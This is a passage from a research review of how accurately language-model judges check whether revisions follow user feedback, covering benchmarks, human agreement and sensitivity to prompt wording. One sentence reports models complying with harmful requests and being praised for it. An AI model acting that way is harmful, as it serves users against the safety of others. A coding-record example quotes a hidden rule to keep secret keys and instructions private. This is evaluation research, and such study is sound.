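The check determines which revision should win, so the quality judge is wrong by definition whenever it disagrees. The experiment therefore can't show that the check is more accurate unless something else confirms the check's verdicts. Human annotators did confirm them, but they found it too hard to choose between the paired revisions themselves, so nobody knows how often people would have preferred the revision that the check favoured.

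The annotators agreed well with the check on planted faults (kappa 0.81, 94 revisions) but poorly on real comments (kappa 0.24, 63 revisions). The check may therefore be more reliable than a quality score only when the feedback is almost an explicit constraint. When the feedback is a bare complaint, the check has much of the vagueness of a quality judgement.

The poor agreement also undermines the 34% and 54% figures on real comments. Across the four sets of revisions, the check passed about 60%. If the annotators passed the same share, a kappa of 0.24 means they disagreed with the check on more than a third of revisions. A case counts against the quality judge only if the check was right to pass one revision and fail the other. If the check's errors on the two revisions are unrelated, people would confirm both verdicts in only about 38% of those cases. This is a rough estimate from a small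 sample, but it suggests that many of the quality judge's apparent errors on real comments may not be errors.

A smaller problem is that some of the planted faults may not be real faults. Annotators examined 64 of the faulty responses and found 59 clearly wrong, two borderline and one still acceptable. They couldn't assess the other two. If one in 64 is acceptable, about 30 of the 2,000 responses contain no real fault. A capable reviser would have no reason to make the requested change in those cases unless asked to, so they would tend to be among the 205 cases that count against the judge. Including borderline responses would raise the number to about 90. These estimates rest on three responses and could easily be far off, but even a low rate of failed planting could distort a group as small as 205.

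Gemini models also planted the faults, wrote the larger reviser's versions and made both judgements, so they may share some mistakes.

### Why a judge passes over the corrected revision

The quality judge could usually recognise the planted faults. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave it the original response and the faulty copy without the feedback, it chose the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the kind of fault. But the two texts were almost identical, so comparing them drew attention to the fault, whereas two independent revisions can differ in almost every sentence.

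The 205 cases are harder than average, since the larger reviser had failed to fix those faults unaided, but this doesn't explain the whole drop to 54.6%. The judge failed to choose the original in about 1.5% of these simple comparisons, or roughly 30 out of 2,000. Even if all 30 involved faults from the 205 cases, it would still have chosen the original in about 85% of those cases. So in many cases the judge could tell that the faulty version was worse, but either missed the fault among the other differences or gave it too little weight.

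Other judges have trouble even with small changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether judges keep their verdict after a harmless edit and change it after a minimal edit to the substance. Judges scored 0.945 for steadiness on harmless edits but only 0.319 for responsiveness to substantive ones. A judge comparing an original with a faulty copy has only one difference to consider, whereas a verdict that already rests on several other features may not change when one fact does.

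Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that style outweighs the fault. They had a model name the main improvement in each revision. With feedback, it was more often in content (factuality, completeness and logic) and less often in tone, conciseness or formatting. They also had the larger reviser revise its unsuccessful revisions again. Judges preferred a second revision without feedback to one with feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the second revision with feedback fixed the fault, the judge chose it 34.2% of the time. Another round of general polishing seems to have made the uncorrected response even more attractive.

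A bias towards style is plausible, since *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style-bias scores between 0.10 and 0.76 for model judges before any attempt to reduce the bias. But the planted-error experiment doesn't isolate style, because a second general revision may also improve the substance of other parts of the response. Acting on feedback can also damage other parts, as happened when AI agents revised research reports after specific requests. To test for a style bias, researchers would need pairs of revisions that differ only in style and in whether they fix the fault.

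### Whether a model can judge what it can't fix

The researchers' second explanation is that a model judges badly where it can't solve the problem itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the smaller reviser in which only the one made with feedback had fixed the fault. They then split the pairs by how Flash had done when it revised the same faulty responses itself. Flash chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the fault both with and without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback.

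Using another model's revisions was sensible because it let the researchers vary Flash's success as a reviser while keeping a fixed standard for its success as a judge. However, some faults are harder to notice than others, which would lower performance on both tasks without one failure causing the other. The paper's title says that models cannot detect the signal in user feedback. This is too strong, since the judge was right 72.2% of the time on faults it hadn't fixed unaided.

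The quality of the competing revision seems to matter at least as much. When Flash judged its own revisions of faults that it could fix only with feedback, it chose correctly 54.4% of the time. In the 72.2% result, Flash was also judging revisions of faults it had failed to fix without feedback, but a weaker writer had produced those revisions. An uncorrected response is probably harder to reject when the rest of it is good.

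*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some link between solving and judging. It models a judge without a reference answer as solving the task itself and then comparing its solution with the response, so the judge can be only as reliable as its own solution. The model covers tasks with a single answer and excludes judges that have a rubric or outside evidence. An incorporation check has the feedback as outside evidence, so in principle it can recognise a fix that the judge could not have produced.

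Experiments have found a weaker link between answering and judging than the theory implies. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 11 models answered questions and then judged other models' answers to them. Judges did better on questions they had answered correctly, but part of this advantage came from a tendency to call answers correct. After controlling for whether the judged answer was right, the correlation between answering and judging correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 comparisons and never exceeded 0.5.

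*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger solvers were better judges on average, but models still misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. A judge that can fix a fault evidently won't always notice it.

### More information or a narrower question

In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, the incorporation check had a narrower question than the quality judge and much better information. Separating the two effects would require adding a quality judge that sees the initial response and the feedback but still has to say which revision is better. If that judge were nearly as accurate as the check, the information would explain most of the difference. If it still chose polished but uncorrected revisions, the narrower question would matter more. The experiment would also need human verdicts on the pairs, so that the check was not the only standard.

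Other studies have varied one of these things at a time. Kumar and colleagues asked judges the same question and changed only whether they saw the source that a text had to be consistent with. Without the source, the three judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on faulty and on sound items) of 0.565 to 0.587, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With it, they reached 0.775 to 0.795. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but every judge did much better with the source than any judge did without it.

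Supplying the right answer has a similar effect on comparisons between two responses. When Sun and colleagues put the answer in the prompt, models that had differed widely in judging ability all reached about 95% accuracy. *Gained in Translation* (2026), on reasoning in several languages, also found that pairwise judges with privileged information were more accurate and less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

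More material doesn't always help, though. Kumar and colleagues found that showing a correct reference summary alongside a news article removed 82% of the gain in precision from showing the article alone. An article can have many acceptable summaries, and a judge who sees one good example may treat differences from it as faults. Feedback that suggests one of several possible fixes could mislead a judge in the same way.

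*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows the effect of the question most clearly. It studies explanations of why a set of rules denied someone's request. In one case, a family is ineligible for public housing because of both its savings and a home it owns, but the explanation mentions only the savings. The explanation is true, but a family that acts on it will be turned down again.

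GPT-6 Luna rated these explanations in separate calls, with the same information but a different question each time. Its score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen explanation that would work above one that wouldn't, where 0.5 is guessing. Luna scored 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, and 0.89 when asked to rate overall quality. Narrowing the question therefore helped even without extra information, although the narrow question was also exactly what the researchers were measuring.

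Arunkumar V also found limits to this benefit. In another test, judges answered a different narrow question, whether the stated reasons were true. Luna scored only 0.62, because a true reason can still be useless to the person who receives it. An incorporation check has the same weakness when the feedback is accurate but unimportant. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse on the question about approval (0.67) than on overall quality (0.84), so a narrower question isn't easier for every model.

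The order of the questions also mattered. Luna's quality ratings reached 0.94 when the same prompt first asked whether the advice would work. An overseer might likewise get better quality judgements by first asking the judge whether the revision followed the feedback, though nobody has tested this.

These studies use different measures, so we can't tell exactly how much each factor contributes to the difference between the two judgements. But the information given to the judge had such large effects that it probably explains much of the check's advantage on planted faults. An overseer who has the feedback can give it to either kind of judge, so this part of the advantage doesn't come from asking a narrower question.

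### The case that real feedback is too noisy

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), an earlier study, comes closest to the missing condition, though its conclusions about feedback were much less favourable. It used users' complaints from two collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. GPT-4o-mini wrote one new response from the original request alone, and another after also seeing the earlier response and the complaint. A reward model then scored both responses twice, first with only the request and then with the complaint added.

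| Collection | Feedback version wins, scorer without the complaint | Feedback version wins, scorer with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 19% | 48% |
| WildChat | 9% | 44% |

Showing the scorer the complaint removed most of the deficit, which is consistent with missing information causing much of the problem. But the responses written with feedback still didn't win. This comparison is close to the missing condition, except that the scorer never saw the initial response, one of the two candidates was a fresh attempt instead of a revision, and nobody had established which response should win.

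When a scorer isn't shown the complaint, a low score may not be a mistake. The complaint may add a new requirement, as with the vegan pasta recipe, and a scorer given only the original request has no reason to reward a response for meeting it. A planted fault is different because it makes the response wrong for the original request too.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps in training. They trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new responses from each collection. On a benchmark of short questions, the models did better with responses written with feedback than with responses written from scratch in three of four comparisons, and almost the same in the fourth. On a benchmark of longer and harder questions, they did worse with the feedback responses in all four. Mistral trained on WildChat, for example, scored 31.8 with the feedback responses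 and 51.7 with those written from scratch.

Nobody had given feedback on the benchmark questions, so those losses can't be due to the judge not seeing it. GPT-4 did the scoring, so a preference for style may have contributed. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at what users want but haven't said, which makes its answers worse when the instructions are already detailed and clear.

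They also found other kinds of noise. Users sometimes praised a model for complying with a harmful request, so positive feedback isn't always a sign of a good response. In conversations that people had labelled in full, only 61% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini flagged as feedback were feedback, and it found just 36% of the feedback. So some of the "feedback" in the training data probably wasn't feedback.

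The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues either wrote the feedback to match a known fault or used real comments after removing more than half of them as apparent personal preferences. Liu and colleagues kept a much wider range of feedback. Accurate feedback about a definite fault can be very useful even if the average complaint in a chat log is a poor training signal. Human agreement on the real comments in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data was low, which also supports the view that such comments are noisy.

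One way to train on follow-up messages does not use a judge. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability a model gives each token of its response with and without the user's next message in its context. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a sentence and complains, the extra words should become less probable when the complaint is included. Training can use that difference directly, but it still depends on the complaint being worth following.

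Even very vague feedback can help when it is true. Telling the smaller reviser only that a response with a planted fault was wrong raised its success from 49.2% to 59.5%. Naming the problem raised it to 65.9%, and giving the fix raised it to 80.8%. The larger reviser gained only about 3 points from the vaguest feedback. On reversed causes it did worse with that feedback (79.6%) than with none (84.8%), though this may be chance, since there were only about 100 cases. All these comments matched a planted fault. A reviser that gets the same complaint from a real user also has to work out whether there is anything to fix.

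## Human-labelled benchmarks: how accurately judges verify single requirements

Few incorporation checks have human labels for comparison. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their judge with people on only 157 revisions. Far more human labels exist for compliance checks, with thousands of cases in which both a model judge and a person decided whether a response met one requirement. Both kinds of check test one specific thing, so a judge that often gets compliance wrong is unlikely to be reliable on incorporation.

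Despite the likeness, a compliance check needs no earlier version, and it starts from a requirement that somebody wrote before the response existed, usually as a yes-or-no question, whereas feedback may be a hurried complaint about a draft. Benchmark builders also discard requirements that are hard to judge. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) dropped about 6% of their collected requirements because they were ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) kept a constraint only if three model judges gave the same verdict in at least 70% of trials.

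An overseer can't discard vague feedback, so accuracy on these benchmarks probably reflects how well judges check feedback like "It should be 14 March" but overstates how well they check most complaints from real users.

### Accuracy when most requirements are met

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh et al., 2026) uses 141 instructions containing 653 constraints, taken from two existing benchmarks. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the responses, because stronger models would have satisfied nearly every constraint. Annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". For example, one instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response has two grammatical sentences, but the second mentions "a lone tree", so it gets "yes" for the number of sentences and the grammar, and "no" for avoiding the letter.

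Three people independently labelled a tenth of the instructions. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.88, so unclear labels can explain only some of the judges' errors.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 |
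| Answering "yes" every time | 0.850 | 0.306 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 |

The fourth row, calculated from the labels, shows the accuracy of always answering "yes", which is correct for 555 of the 653 constraints. The most accurate judge got only about five more constraints right than this rule, and eight of the eleven settings that Lee and colleagues tested did worse than it. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the top four rows are indistinguishable on accuracy.

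This result doesn't make the judges useless. Compliant cases outnumber the rest by almost six to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces many errors. A judge that wrongly marks down 10% of the compliant cases, about 56 of them, must label 56 of the other 98 correctly to match the accuracy of a rule that labels every case compliant.

When reasoning was turned on for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, its accuracy fell from 0.855 to 0.836, but its macro-F1 rose from 0.518 to 0.569. Choosing by accuracy would have meant leaving reasoning off, even though the model was then worse at telling the labels apart. Macro-F1 also has a weakness on this benchmark, because the "partial" label counts for a third of the score but has only 33 cases.

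Judges had most trouble with partly satisfied constraints, which most judges marked "yes" more often than "partial". Revisions are likely to produce many such cases, because a comment often asks for several things and a reviser may do only some of them. In Yen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 44% of revisions addressed all of the feedback. If it also tends to mark partly satisfied requests as fully satisfied, that figure is too high.

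### How far verdicts move

Lee and colleagues also tested the judges' consistency by running each one five times on identical material, with random sampling turned on. The share of constraints on which a judge changed its verdict at least once was 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, 14.7% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest judge.

They then turned random sampling off and altered the prompt by reordering the constraints, changing the layout of the list or moving the sections around, without rewording any constraint. This changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. In a third test, paraphrasing or rearranging the responses in ways that people had confirmed did not affect any label changed 3.6% to 7.5% of verdicts.

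The five-run figures look worse partly because they count any disagreement among five runs, while the others compare one altered run with one original. In a fairer comparison, which takes runs two at a time, repeating the prompt changed 2.5% of verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, and rearranging it changed 6.2%. Rearranging changed more verdicts than repeating in six of the nine settings for commercial models, so an overseer who tests a judge by rerunning the same prompt will often overestimate its stability.

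When altering the prompt or response changed whether a judge's verdict was correct, it usually fixed errors about as often as it introduced them. This instability matters less for an average over many revisions than for a decision about one. Several commercial judges were least stable when judging whether a response was faithful to the supplied material, which is also what factual corrections usually concern.

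### Showing the judge only the relevant passage

Judges in *MCJudgeBench* read the whole response, and *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing them less of it helps. In this benchmark, a model drafts a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. For example, the section on the history of the ice hockey world championships might have to be in German and explain the tournament's origins. Programs check the constraints on language and wording, and a model judge checks those on content, tables, lists and code.

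To test the judge, people labelled 305 constraint-response pairs, marking 227 as compliant and 78 as non-compliant. The judge scored each pair from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or above counted as acceptance.

| Judge | Material shown | Compliant cases accepted | Non-compliant cases accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 205 of 227 | 74 of 78 | 0.444 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 224 of 227 | 68 of 78 | 0.541 |
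| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant passage | 131 of 227 | 29 of 78 | 0.558 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant passage | 221 of 227 | 45 of 78 | 0.730 |

When given the whole document, Gemma accepted 292 of the 305 cases and caught only 10 of the 78 failures. When given the passage, it caught 33 of the failures and wrongly rejected only three more compliant cases. Two other models tested only on the passage, including one with 8 billion parameters, also did better than Gemma did with the whole document.

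Failure to find the right passage can't fully explain judges' errors on long documents, although Goldstein and colleagues conclude that it is the main cause. In the passage condition, they also replaced the original request, with all its constraints, with a short request for that section, so the judge had fewer competing instructions to read. Even when given the right passage, Gemma still accepted 45 of the 78 failures.

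The effect on Qwen2.5-32B was less favourable. It went from accepting nearly everything to rejecting 42% of the compliant cases, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 59%, although its macro-F1 rose. The sampling may exaggerate this effect, because the sample was balanced partly by the verdicts of a baseline judge, apparently Qwen2.5-32B. This probably gave the model's rejections more weight than they would have in ordinary use.

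The counterpart for revisions is to show the judge the feedback and the old and new wording of the changed passage. A program can find the changes by comparing the two versions. The excerpt needn't be exact, since giving LIFT's judge the whole enclosing section instead of only the relevant table or list changed macro-F1 by at most one point. Nobody seems to have tested this method on revisions, and it would fail in some cases. If a wrong date appears twice and the reviser corrects it only once, the judge would see the corrected passage and miss the remaining error. If the reviser rewrites the whole text, there is no small passage to show.

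### How far to trust a pass

LIFT's best judge accepted 97.4% of the compliant cases (221 of 227) and 57.7% of the non-compliant ones (45 of 78). Suppose it judged revisions equally well. The chance that a revision which passed really complied is

0.974p / (0.974p + 0.577(1 − p))

where p is the share of all revisions that comply. If 90% comply, this is 0.876 / (0.876 + 0.058), or about 94%. If half comply, it is 0.487 / (0.487 + 0.288), or about 63%.

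| Share of revisions that comply | Complied, given a pass on the whole document | Complied, given a pass on the passage | Did not comply, given a fail on the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 64% |
| 50% | 53% | 63% | 94% |
| 44% | 47% | 57% | 95% |

When most revisions comply, a pass adds little information and a fail adds more, as with the imaginary judge used earlier. The last row uses the share from Yen and colleagues' difficult tasks. There, a pass on the passage means a 57% chance that the revision complied, compared with 79% for the earlier judge.

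These figures are illustrative. The sample was stratified by constraint type and by a judge's verdicts, so the acceptance rates may not match those on an ordinary stream of documents, let alone revisions.

### Stronger judges and more definite requirements

Peng and colleagues found that judges performed much better on much longer material. Their 2,458 human-labelled checks cover research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens and records of coding agents at work averaging about 49,000. For each check, the judge received the full report or record and one requirement. Their measure is balanced accuracy, given here as a percentage.

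| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

By the same measure, LIFT's best judge scored about 56 when given the whole document and 70 when given the passage. The strongest judges in the table did about as well as the human annotators, whose score is probably a little too high because their own labels were used to produce the final labels.

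Newer and larger models can't explain all of this difference, since Qwen3.5-9B also did well on the research reports. The requirements probably matter as much. People wrote this benchmark's requirements, and Peng and colleagues removed any that combined several conditions or called for a subjective preference. A language model generated LIFT's content requirements, and some are loose, such as exploring the significance of a championship. A judge can easily accept a passage that only mentions the subject. On revisions, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge likewise agreed with people far more when the feedback spelled out the fix. LIFT's stratified sample may also have been harder.

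On the coding records, judges still made errors that matter for oversight. In a simplified example based on a real case, an assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys and never to mention the rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and cites the rule. The judge is checking whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It passes the response because the assistant kept the key secret, which is a different requirement.

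*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on difficult checks, keeping only those on which four judges initially disagreed. Models assigned most of the labels for these 3,486 checks, and people agreed with 85% of a sample of 160. On the harder part of the set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of about 56%, barely better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 reached 85%, but the labels for that part had been settled by agreement between o3 and another model.

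Humans labelled every check in a separate set of 506. The four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. An overseer with limited human time could therefore have people review the cases where the judges disagree.

Pan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when they checked one requirement at a time than a whole list at once. Peng and colleagues report a similar loss of accuracy when one prompt contained several requirements. So a revision that responds to five comments probably needs five separate checks.

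### Judges that are too lenient and judges that are too strict

LIFT's judge erred mostly by accepting too much, and *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, suggests the same. The study aims to separate compliance from success at the task, since a summary can be accurate and still exceed its word limit. It used programs to check the simpler constraints and GPT-4o-mini to check eight that needed judgement, such as supporting every claim with a reason. Two experts checked 250 responses. The judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts.

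Purpura and colleagues call this highly reliable, but the always-yes problem applies here too. In the main results, the judge passed about 94% of responses, averaged over eight constraints and seven models. If the sample was similar and the agreement figures are plain percentages, the judge failed only about 6% of responses but disagreed with the first expert on 18%. At least two-thirds of the disagreements would then be responses that the judge passed and the expert failed.

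Canaverde and colleagues, by contrast, found that two judges recognised violations more reliably than compliance. They had two models answer 500 tasks, each paired with a constraint, once told to obey the constraint and once told to break it. Their most accurate judge, GLM-4.7, recognised 98.6% of the violations but only 91.1% of the compliant answers. GPT-oss-120B, which they went on to use because it was cheaper to run, recognised 98.8% of the violations and 88.3% of the compliant answers.

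The test was easy in two ways. A model told to break a rule probably breaks it conspicuously, whereas a reviser that falls short is usually trying to comply. Three of the four judges tested were also in the panel used to remove constraints on which judges disagreed. The judges' apparent strictness may be partly an artefact, because the researchers checked only some of the answers by hand. A model told to obey a constraint sometimes fails, and a judge that correctly reported the failure would have been marked wrong.

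The evidence that the judge was too strict is stronger in *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark of browser games written by AI systems. People who played the games found that 85.4% of the requirements shown to the system were met, while the judge passed only 47.0% (kappa 0.16). For requirements withheld from the system, the figures were 60.0% and 46.7% (kappa 0.43). Only one person labelled each game, and the labellers couldn't decide on about a fifth of the requirements. Still, the judge evidently rejected many features that worked for a player.

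A judge's bias therefore depends on the material, so an overseer can't correct for it with a rule of thumb. A lenient judge passes revisions that ignored the feedback, while a strict one rejects revisions that followed it and, if used as a reward, would penalise the revisers that made them. Labelling a few hundred revisions by hand, with enough failures among them, would show which problem a particular judge has.

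### Whether people agree more about compliance than about quality

Testing whether the check is more reliable than a quality score requires the same raters to judge both on the same items. There seems to be no such study of written revisions. The nearest evidence comes from image editing, where a person or model sees a picture, an instruction such as "make the car red" and the edited picture, and judges whether the edit followed the instruction. The original picture corresponds to the initial response and the instruction to the feedback, so this task is closer to an incorporation check than anything in the text benchmarks above. The main difference is that the instruction is a command rather than a criticism.

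Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, had experts rank five edits of the same picture in three ways. Four experts worked alone, and eight worked in pairs that discussed each case. The table gives their strictest measure of how often the rankings matched:

| What the experts ranked | Working alone | Working in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| How well the edit followed the instruction | 90.3% | 93.3% |
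| How well it preserved everything else | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

Experts working alone agreed 11 points more often about whether the instruction was followed than about overall quality. After they discussed their judgments, the difference fell to 3 points, which suggests that much of the disagreement about quality came from details that one person had missed rather than from differences in taste.

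Some of the 11 points may come from the method, which let experts rank edits as equal. The finished benchmark has 944 pairs in which one edit followed the instruction better and 1,238 in which one was better overall. If both counts come from the same pictures, the experts declared more ties about the instruction. Two people who rank most edits as equal will agree more often by chance, and these percentages don't correct for that.

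*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for chance agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which also treats a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Annotators scored edits from 1 to 4, and alpha was 0.67 for following the instruction and 0.60 for visual quality, which covers realism and appearance and so is narrower than overall quality. The advantage for instructions is modest, and 0.67 is well below the agreement in *MCJudgeBench*. The 4-point scale may be one reason, and another is that the instruction score also had to account for changes nobody asked for.

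People agreed more about which edit followed the instruction than about which was better overall, but models did not consistently judge instruction following more accurately. In Luo and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 picked the edit that people preferred in 77.7% of pairs on instruction following and 75.5% on overall quality. GPT-4.1 did better on overall quality (70.5% against 67.3%), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro (72.2% against 70.3%). The scoring method probably lowered accuracy on instruction following, because a judge had to give the preferred edit a strictly higher score. The instruction-following score was a single number, so it produced more ties than the overall score, which combined several.

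Averaging over repeated runs breaks many of those ties. When Luo and colleagues averaged four runs of the smallest judge they had trained, its accuracy rose from 59.2% to 72.2% on instruction following and from 65.9% to 72.7% on overall quality. With the same averaging, each of the two larger versions also had accuracies within a point of each other on the two questions. Even in this fairer comparison, these judges were no more accurate on instruction following than on overall quality.

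All three general-purpose judges were least accurate at judging whether an edit had preserved the rest of the picture (66.9% for GPT-5, 60.2% for GPT-4.1 and 56.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Discussion also helped the human experts most on this question, because one person alone easily overlooks a small distortion in the background. An overseer who wants to catch regressions in a revision should probably ask about them separately, and shouldn't rely on a single reader.

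## Repeated judging: changes of wording and shared mistakes

An overseer who doubts a judge's verdict can run the same prompt again, reword the question or ask a different model. How much this helps depends on why the judge was wrong. Suppose the feedback on the bridge summary asks for the right closing date and the cost of the repairs, and the reviser corrects the date but leaves out the cost. If the judge passes this revision on one run and fails it on the next with an identical prompt, the error is random. If the judge passes it when asked whether the revision "addresses" the feedback but fails it when asked whether the revision "carries out" the feedback, the error comes from the wording. The judge may also treat a half-finished request as finished, as most judges in *MCJudgeBench* tended to do, and pass the revision under every wording. More verdicts from the same judge would then make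 the mistake look more certain without correcting it.

### What averaging removes

Suppose the judge scores each revision, and its error is the sum of a persistent part, an effect of the wording and random variation. If these are unrelated and have variances B, W and E across revisions, then an average over m wordings, with n runs of each, has an error variance of

B + W/m + E/(mn)

Running one prompt many times reduces only the E term. Using more wordings of the prompt reduces both W and E, but the overseer cannot reduce B with this judge.

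In practice it is easier to measure how closely the errors of different verdicts move together. Take k verdicts whose errors each have variance σ², with an average correlation of r between pairs. The variance of their sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ² (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

An average of n verdicts with unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the formula that Nee and colleagues used for the effective number of independent votes:

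n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If an overseer asks one judge the same question in five wordings and the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the five verdicts count as only 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent votes. The typical size of the error (its standard deviation) falls by only 13%. More wordings would barely help, because the number of independent votes can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.4 here.

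The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation on a narrow task. Seven models, with three prompts each, checked whether a product description supported a stated detail, such as a laptop stand being silver. The same model's errors under different prompts had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for errors by models from different developers. At 0.53, five wordings would be worth 1.6 independent votes. This may partly explain why averaging Scheurer and colleagues' five wordings did no better than the best single one.

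### How much the wording matters

A judge that changes its verdict when a prompt is reworded might also have changed it if the same prompt were repeated. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated the two effects using 880 items and 25 judges. Each judge saw an item under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and also answered repeats of identical prompts. The effect of rewording is the judge's rate of agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its rate across the two wordings.

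Measuring only one of these rates can be misleading. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating whenever a prompt was repeated, but a different rating for a third of the summaries when the instruction was reworded. Rerunning one prompt would have made it look perfectly stable. One DeepSeek V4 Flash set-up had the opposite problem. Its ratings matched on 63.0% of repeats and 62.8% of rewordings, so the wording seemed to make no difference, but only because the ratings were so noisy.

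The noise hides the effect for a mathematical reason. If p and q are the probabilities of an answer under the two wordings, the expected cost of rewording is half the sum of (p − q)² over the possible answers. A judge that always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other loses 100 points of agreement. A judge that answers "yes" 60% of the time to one and 40% to the other loses only 4 points, although its most common answer has also flipped. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. The remaining judges gave these averages:

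| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which passage better answers the query? | A or B | 3.4 points |
| Which response is better? | A or B | 4.5 points |
| How coherent is the summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same coherence ratings, reduced to high or low | High or low | 7.4 points |

The yes/no question resembles an incorporation check in form, while choosing the better response is an overall-quality judgement. The yes/no question was no steadier than the choice, and the small difference between them could be chance, since each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The five-point rating was much less steady, but most of its extra instability disappeared when the researchers counted 4 and 5 as high and everything else as low. These results support asking for a yes or no instead of a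 rating, but they give no reason to expect a narrow question to be steadier than a choice of the better response.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The tasks differed in their texts as well as their questions. The judge also had to decide from its own knowledge whether a statement was true, whereas an incorporation check gives the judge the feedback and both versions.

Having the relevant evidence in view does seem to help. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used five wordings of each question, five judge models and 12 datasets. They measured agreement between wordings with Fleiss' kappa:

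| Question | Answer | Kappa across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer follow from the supplied evidence? | 1 to 5 | 0.69 |
| Is the answer correct, given a reference answer? | 1 to 5 | 0.47 |
| Is the reply interesting, specific, understandable or good? (four separate questions) | Yes or no | 0.26–0.39 |
| How good is the response overall? | 1 to 10 | 0.28 |

The yes/no questions did little better than the ten-point quality rating, probably because "interesting" is vague in either format. The steadiest question asked the judge to compare an answer with evidence it was given, as an incorporation check does. But that steadiness didn't extend to every use of the verdicts. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the correctness of their answers, rewording changed 43.3% of the rank positions, while on one set of overall-quality ratings it changed none.

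The paper gives the average kappa across all the questions as 0.24 in one place and 0.40 in another. Both are far below the 0.89 that the judges reached when given an identical prompt repeatedly with almost no random sampling, and the 0.80 that ten human annotators reached with the reworded instructions. But at a temperature of 0.7, which makes sampling more random, repeating one prompt gave a kappa of only 0.39. So when an overseer leaves sampling on, random variation can reduce agreement as much as rewording the prompt does.

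Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested only judgements of quality. Two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on clearer cases would probably vary less. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses, so some of the variation may come from a preference for one position. Turning off random sampling reduced the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. A second wording changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 tests, but Yagubyan did not repeat the first wording for comparison, so some of those verdicts may have been close enough to change anyway.

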